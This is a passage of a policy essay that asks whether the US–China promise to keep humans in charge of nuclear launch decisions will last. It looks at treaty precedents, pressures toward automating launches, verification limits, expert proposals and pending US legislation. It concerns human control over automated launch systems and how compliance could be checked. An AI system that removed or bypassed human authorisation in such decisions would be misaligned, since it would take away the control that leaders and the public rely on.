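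The 1971 Seabed Treaty has done much better, lasting over 50 years. It bans states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The military case for such weapons has probably stayed weak because a missile submarine can move and hide, while a seabed base cannot. This suggests that low utility can support an agreement for a long time if the reasons for that low utility don't change. Secure submarines give the United States and Britain a fairly lasting reason to do without automatic launch, but distrust of today's AI could fade within a few years.

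The negotiators also excluded from the ban activities that their militaries wanted to continue. The Soviet Union proposed banning all military activity on the seabed, but the United States refused because it used sensors there to detect submarines, and the final treaty let it keep the sensors. Biden and Xi's sentence is similarly narrow, since it leaves militaries free to use AI for warning and planning. One important difference is that countries could check the treaty through their own observation, which would not work for launch software. American negotiators argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to hide easily.

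Scharre and Lamberth count the Seabed Treaty as a success because states have kept to it. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to that, though, since a state that never wanted nuclear weapons on the seabed would have behaved the same way. The same doubt applies to the Lima statement.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows that an agreement can fail even when the weapons it bans seem to have little military value. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, which made restraint easier. But while the Soviet Union was joining the convention, it was building a new generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s.

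Soviet officials evidently thought these weapons were worth having, whatever other governments believed. The convention had no inspection system to catch violations, and a country that suspected one could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An automatic launch system might be even easier to hide than a weapons programme, because it would need only sensors, software and radio links that a nuclear-armed state already has.

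Still, the incentive to cheat is different. A secret stock of biological weapons becomes more valuable when rivals give up theirs, because they can no longer respond in kind. But a state that feared a decapitation strike would have about the same reason to build an automatic launch system whether or not its rivals kept their promise to leave launches to people.

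## What would test whether the promise lasts?

If governments leave nuclear launches to people mainly because they would gain little from using machines, the promise should be harder to keep when they would gain more. Seven developments could have that effect. Most would make leaders doubt that they or their weapons would survive an attack. The others would change how much leaders trust machines or fear a rival's machines.

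### What could make automation more useful

Automation becomes tempting when warning times are too short for people to confer. Defense Daily's *Officials* reported in December 2026 that the US armed forces were close to fielding their first hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can avoid detection by distant radars for longer than ballistic missiles can. The American weapons carry conventional warheads, but a country under attack might not know that in time.

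Pakistan has already faced this problem. During its conflict with India in May 2025, an Indian cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a reason to make India's attack sound reckless, but the two countries are close enough for the figure to be plausible. Nobody can brief a leader in 45 seconds, so Pakistan could either let a machine respond or wait to see what landed. It did not use nuclear weapons, but Su and colleagues still see a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI.

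The United States and Britain's best reason for waiting would weaken if their submarines became easier to find. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, better sensors and quantum computing could expose US missile submarines. Su and colleagues also mention a December 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Britain would probably be in danger first, because an enemy might need to find only its one submarine on patrol. But no country has publicly shown that it can continuously track another's missile submarines. The Livermore report proposed putting land-based missiles on mobile launchers, so even people who worry about the submarines are asking for weapons that are harder to destroy rather than faster decisions.

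Leaders have had more reason to fear decapitation since the capture of Venezuela's president and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in early 2026. North Korea is the most exposed, and its revised constitution suggests it would delegate launch authority to people rather than automate it. Russia shares the fear and already has Perimeter. ChinaTalk introduced its interview with Vaddi and McGuire as explaining why the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does".

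China's reported move towards launch on warning matters most for the Lima statement because Xi is one of the two leaders who made it. American officials cite China's many new missile silos as evidence. Silos can't be hidden, which makes launching on warning more attractive. But China could also have built them to give an enemy too many targets, and the claim that it is moving towards launch on warning comes from a rival's defence department.

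Launching within minutes might not suit the Chinese system. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes work by Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who observed that Chinese officials won't talk to Americans in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. She was writing about crisis calls, but if officials handle nuclear warnings the same way, launch on warning would force Beijing to prepare its leader for very fast decisions, give officers more authority or automate.

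India could come under similar pressure. Some analysts think it is building the ability to launch on warning, partly by storing missiles in sealed canisters with warheads already attached. It has also reportedly discussed buying long-range warning radars from Russia. But *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because its politicians keep firm control of the weapons.

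Missile defences make it riskier to wait before launching. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, a first strike would leave it with 20, and its enemy's defences can stop 15. If it waits, five warheads get through, but if it launches on warning, 85 do. Without the defences, the numbers would be 20 and 100. So with the defences, launching on warning gets 17 times as many warheads through as waiting does, rather than five times as many. Five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but a leader might doubt that threatening five would deter the enemy.

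The United States is trying to build such defences under its Golden Dome programme. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, a Senate committee proposed $9.4 billion for it in the 2027 budget, about $8.1 billion less than the Trump administration wanted. China and Russia would feel the effect first, and China more, because it has fewer weapons. Neither would have to respond by automating. Pakistan, for example, reacted to India's improving defences by developing missiles that carry several warheads each.

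All five developments make speed or guaranteed retaliation more valuable. That strengthens the case for machine control of launch decisions only where people are too slow or might all be dead.

AI that assesses warnings better than people would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch. But a government could get most of that benefit by letting the AI advise an officer. Removing the officer makes sense only if the officer makes the result worse. Suppose 91 of every 100 alarms are real, and an officer who reviews them catches half of the nine false ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones. The officer prevents about 4.5 mistaken launches and blocks about 4.6 justified ones. A country that would lose its weapons by waiting might see little point in keeping the officer. For a country whose submarines would survive an attack, a blocked launch only delays retaliation, so the officer is still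 well worth keeping.

Russia may be the country to watch. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine tasks, had not been fully studied. Su and colleagues, who quote him, say he also thought nuclear weapons needed constant human attention because of their "colossal power". Better technology would remove only the first of these reasons.

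The last possible cause is a belief that a rival has already automated its launch decisions. Copying a rival's dead hand would do little to protect anyone, but leaders may do so for fear of being left behind. Even a false belief could have this effect, as Korobushin's doubtful claim about recorded launch commands on American aircraft suggests.

The United States and China seem most likely to frighten each other this way. When Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he insisted that it had nothing to do with competition, but he also said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026). China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

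The table sets behaviour that would count against human control beside responses that would leave people in charge.

| Development | Who would feel it first | Behaviour that would count against the promise | Response that keeps people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter warning times | Pakistan | Weapons that fire on a sensor report without an officer's approval | Waiting for the missile to land before deciding |
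| Submarines easier to find | Britain | A system that launches by itself when contact with London is lost | More submarines at sea, or mobile missiles |
| Fear of decapitation | North Korea, then Russia | Sensors connected to North Korean missiles; a Perimeter with no crew in the bunker | Delegation to officers |
| Launch on warning in China | China | Computers that can fire silo missiles without an order from the leadership | Faster warnings to leaders who still decide |
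| Better missile defences | China, then Russia | Automatic launch of the whole force on warning | More warheads per missile |
| AI that assesses warnings better than people | Russia | An AI assessment that replaces an officer's authorisation | AI that advises the officer |
| Belief that a rival has automated | United States and China | A programme to match the rival's supposed system | Asking the rival, and protecting commanders better |

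Although North Korea has made no promise, its behaviour would still be evidence about why other states keep theirs.

### What each outcome would mean

Suppose Britain learned that an enemy could follow its patrolling submarine. If Britain could not afford to send out a second one and still refused to automate retaliation, the low utility of automation would not easily explain the refusal. The refusal would suggest that British leaders found the idea morally repugnant or were unwilling to give up the decision.

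How leaders treat officers would help to show whether they keep machines out of launch decisions because of stigma or because they want to keep power themselves. If they gave submarine commanders more freedom to launch but still rejected a machine, stigma would be the better explanation. A wish to keep power would seem more likely if they refused to trust either.

If a state instead automated soon after its forces became vulnerable, that would support the view that it had held back because automation was of little use to it. That view would gain less support if a state with secure forces automated simply because AI had improved, since distrust of the technology would have been holding it back. Leaders might also overestimate what AI could do, just as governments gave up the ban on bombing from balloons before anyone knew how much bombing could achieve.

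Leaders also have to see that the benefit has risen. A government that doesn't believe its submarines are in danger has no reason to act, so its restraint wouldn't show whether the promise lasts. A government with easier options, such as mobile missiles or delegation, can keep the promise without being tested.

Evidence of failure would be stronger than evidence of success. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks low utility and stigma are equally likely to explain a state's restraint. The state has a 60% chance of automating after its forces become vulnerable if the explanation is low utility, and a 10% chance if it is stigma. A confirmed case of automation would raise the observer's confidence in low utility from 50% to about 86%, and confirmed restraint would lower it to about 31%. But if only one automatic system in ten ever became public, an absence of reports would lower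 that confidence only from 50% to about 49%. The test is therefore not very useful unless outsiders can see more than they do now.

### Could anyone see a breach?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, bombers and submarines because they were large and took years to build. Software has no size or fixed location, and an engineer can copy or change it in minutes. A single setting might determine whether the same radars, computers and radios could launch missiles without an officer's approval.

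Showing inspectors the code wouldn't solve this. They would need to know that the same code would run in a war, and the state would be revealing to a possible enemy how to disable its command system. ORF notes that non-nuclear states see this difficulty as a source of insecurity in itself, because they can't tell how widely AI is used in the arsenals around them.

A country could more easily show what people have to do than what software can't do. It could show foreign observers that two officers must turn keys before a missile launches, and explain who holds the codes that unlock the weapons. A computer that has never received a complete code can't launch a missile protected by one, whatever its program contains. A promise never to store complete codes in equipment that can transmit them without human action would rule out an arrangement like Perimeter's radio station more clearly than a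 promise of "human control" does, but compliance would still be hard to check during a crisis.

Another possibility is to physically separate the warning computers from the equipment that sends launch orders. With no cable or radio link between them, a person has to carry the message. Inspectors could look at the gap, and the arrangement would be simple enough to explain to a head of state. But a government could build a connection somewhere else, or add one after the inspectors leave.

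Published procedures and talks about doctrine would prove less, but they are more realistic and would give outsiders something to check. Officials could ask each other what happens if the leader doesn't answer, who is allowed to switch on an automatic system, and whether anyone can stop it afterwards.

The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen could include these questions. Arms Control Today observed that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before China joins arms control talks. The omission might be a small opening, or it might only reflect a shorter statement.

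Domestic oversight avoids part of the secrecy problem, because legislators with security clearance can examine a system without exposing it to a rival. Their public questions don't always get informative answers. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, the British defence ministry replied that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks was under way. The larger drawback is that China, Russia and North Korea have no independent legislature that could provide this oversight. It might make American and British restraint somewhat easier to confirm, but it wouldn't help confirm restraint in the countries with more reason to automate.

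### The Sisson–Jiang proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for reducing these dangers. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reported that neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed their proposals.

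Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. For the Lima statement, this is the most useful of the proposals, because the statement's wording leaves open whether a leader could satisfy it by switching on a system in advance. Agreeing on a definition that settled this question would be difficult, because Washington and Beijing would have to say what their systems do, or at least rule something out. Jiang also proposes an explicit ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, which would add little to what Biden and Xi have already affirmed.

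Both scholars want to prevent AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. This would address one of the pressures on the launch decision, since a government that fears losing contact with its forces has more reason to automate retaliation.

But Sisson's rule would still let a person order such an attack, and the victim would be just as blind. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would do more for stability. It would also require militaries to give up an option they may want, which might be why the scholars proposed a narrower rule. Under either rule, the victim might be unable to tell who had attacked or whether a human had approved the attack.

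Jiang's third idea is a military hotline for incidents involving AI. If a defensive program retaliated against an apparent intrusion, its owner could call to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation. Freeman doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. A caller could also lie about an accident to gain time. The hotline would help little in a 15-minute missile attack, but it might help in a slower crisis if both governments had agreed beforehand who would answer.

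### SIPRI's recommendations

Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, doubt that states will accept a blanket ban on useful technology. They recommend an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine with a nuclear warhead. The ban might have to cover any platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling its system conventional.

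They consider the ban practical because nobody is thought to operate such a system yet. Russia would be the obvious obstacle because it is developing the Poseidon drone. The ban would at least cover visible objects, although a drone with a remote human operator might look exactly like one without.

Their other main approach is to regulate behaviour instead of equipment. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1989 they agreed to avoid dangerous military activities near each other. Similar rules could cover AI-equipped drones that approach missile submarines. Each country could see whether the other was following the rules, which it can't do with launch software. The rules would not govern the launch decision, but they would make countries less afraid for their submarines, a fear that might one day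 make automation attractive.

The institute also wants each country to review how its nuclear systems might fail, as the United States did from 2022, and to include faults in AI models in that review. It recommends that countries set up hotlines for AI incidents, especially between India and Pakistan, and declare how they use AI in their nuclear forces. The internal reviews look the most achievable because no government would have to show a rival anything, but for the same reason they would do little to reassure rivals.

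Some non-nuclear states object to the principle. According to Su and colleagues, their officials have said in private that a rule requiring human control could be read as approval of humans deciding to use nuclear weapons. In 2023, this objection led the United States to remove the nuclear sentence from its declaration on military AI. Nuclear-armed states could answer the objection by stating that the rule doesn't make any use of the weapons lawful or acceptable.

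### Bills before the US Congress

The existing American law, Section 1638, is fairly weak. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists it under "Sense of Congress", a label legislators use for opinions rather than commands. The text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* requires human actions to carry out a president's decision and says that AI should not compromise how the military confirms that orders are genuine.

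In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger restriction in its draft of the annual defence act, which would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023 without success. Two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed the 2026 text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

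The ban would cover roughly what the Lima statement covers and leave the same gaps. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 4656*, 2026) would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that provision out. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would prohibit AI in decisions related to launching nuclear weapons.

Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) links Slotkin's bill to a dispute in which the Pentagon insisted that the AI company Anthropic let it use the technology for "all lawful purposes". If that is the Pentagon's standard, what Congress makes unlawful matters a great deal.

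None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee formally reported its defence bill on 15 June, and negotiators from both chambers had since been reconciling it with the House version. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. It was not yet public whether the negotiators had kept the nuclear ban.

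Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called this one's future uncertain, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. If the ban fails now, it could return quickly, since most people proposing such limits are Democrats.

A statute would give outsiders something to monitor. A president who wanted to automate a launch would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or else break the law or secretly reinterpret it. But someone would still have to check compliance. The committee would assign testing of AI and autonomous systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

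The law would also bind only the United States, which has less reason than most to automate. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who both sponsored the 2023 ban, wrote to Trump in September asking him to get a commitment on human control from Xi. Xi had already affirmed the principle less than two years earlier.

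### Do easy promises lead to harder ones?

Supporters of the Lima statement mostly defend it as a beginning. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that China's agreement was a "valuable first step" and that much work remained. An easy promise can help because officials who have agreed on one sentence can ask each other what it means, and a government that has stated a principle in public will find it more embarrassing to abandon. China has made AI a formal responsibility of its foreign ministry's arms control department, so American negotiators would at least have an office to contact.

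The opposing worry is that the easy promise replaces the difficult ones. Leaders can repeat it at each summit and look responsible while their militaries add AI to everything around the launch decision. Saltini and Pan call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless governments also set standards. Lora Saalman, who co-wrote the SIPRI report, wrote in February 2026 that the Lima statement was an important point of agreement, but that both countries were showing signs of bringing AI deeper into their nuclear systems.

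An older statement gives each side some support. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated the statement in January 2022. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability. The wording was the same, but in 1987 both leaders also wanted fewer missiles and were willing to accept inspections.

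The Lima statement has not led to any firmer commitment in its first two years. A shared definition of human control would be a reasonable sign of progress, because the United States and China could write one without revealing any code, and they would have to decide whether a leader may delegate a launch decision to a machine in advance.
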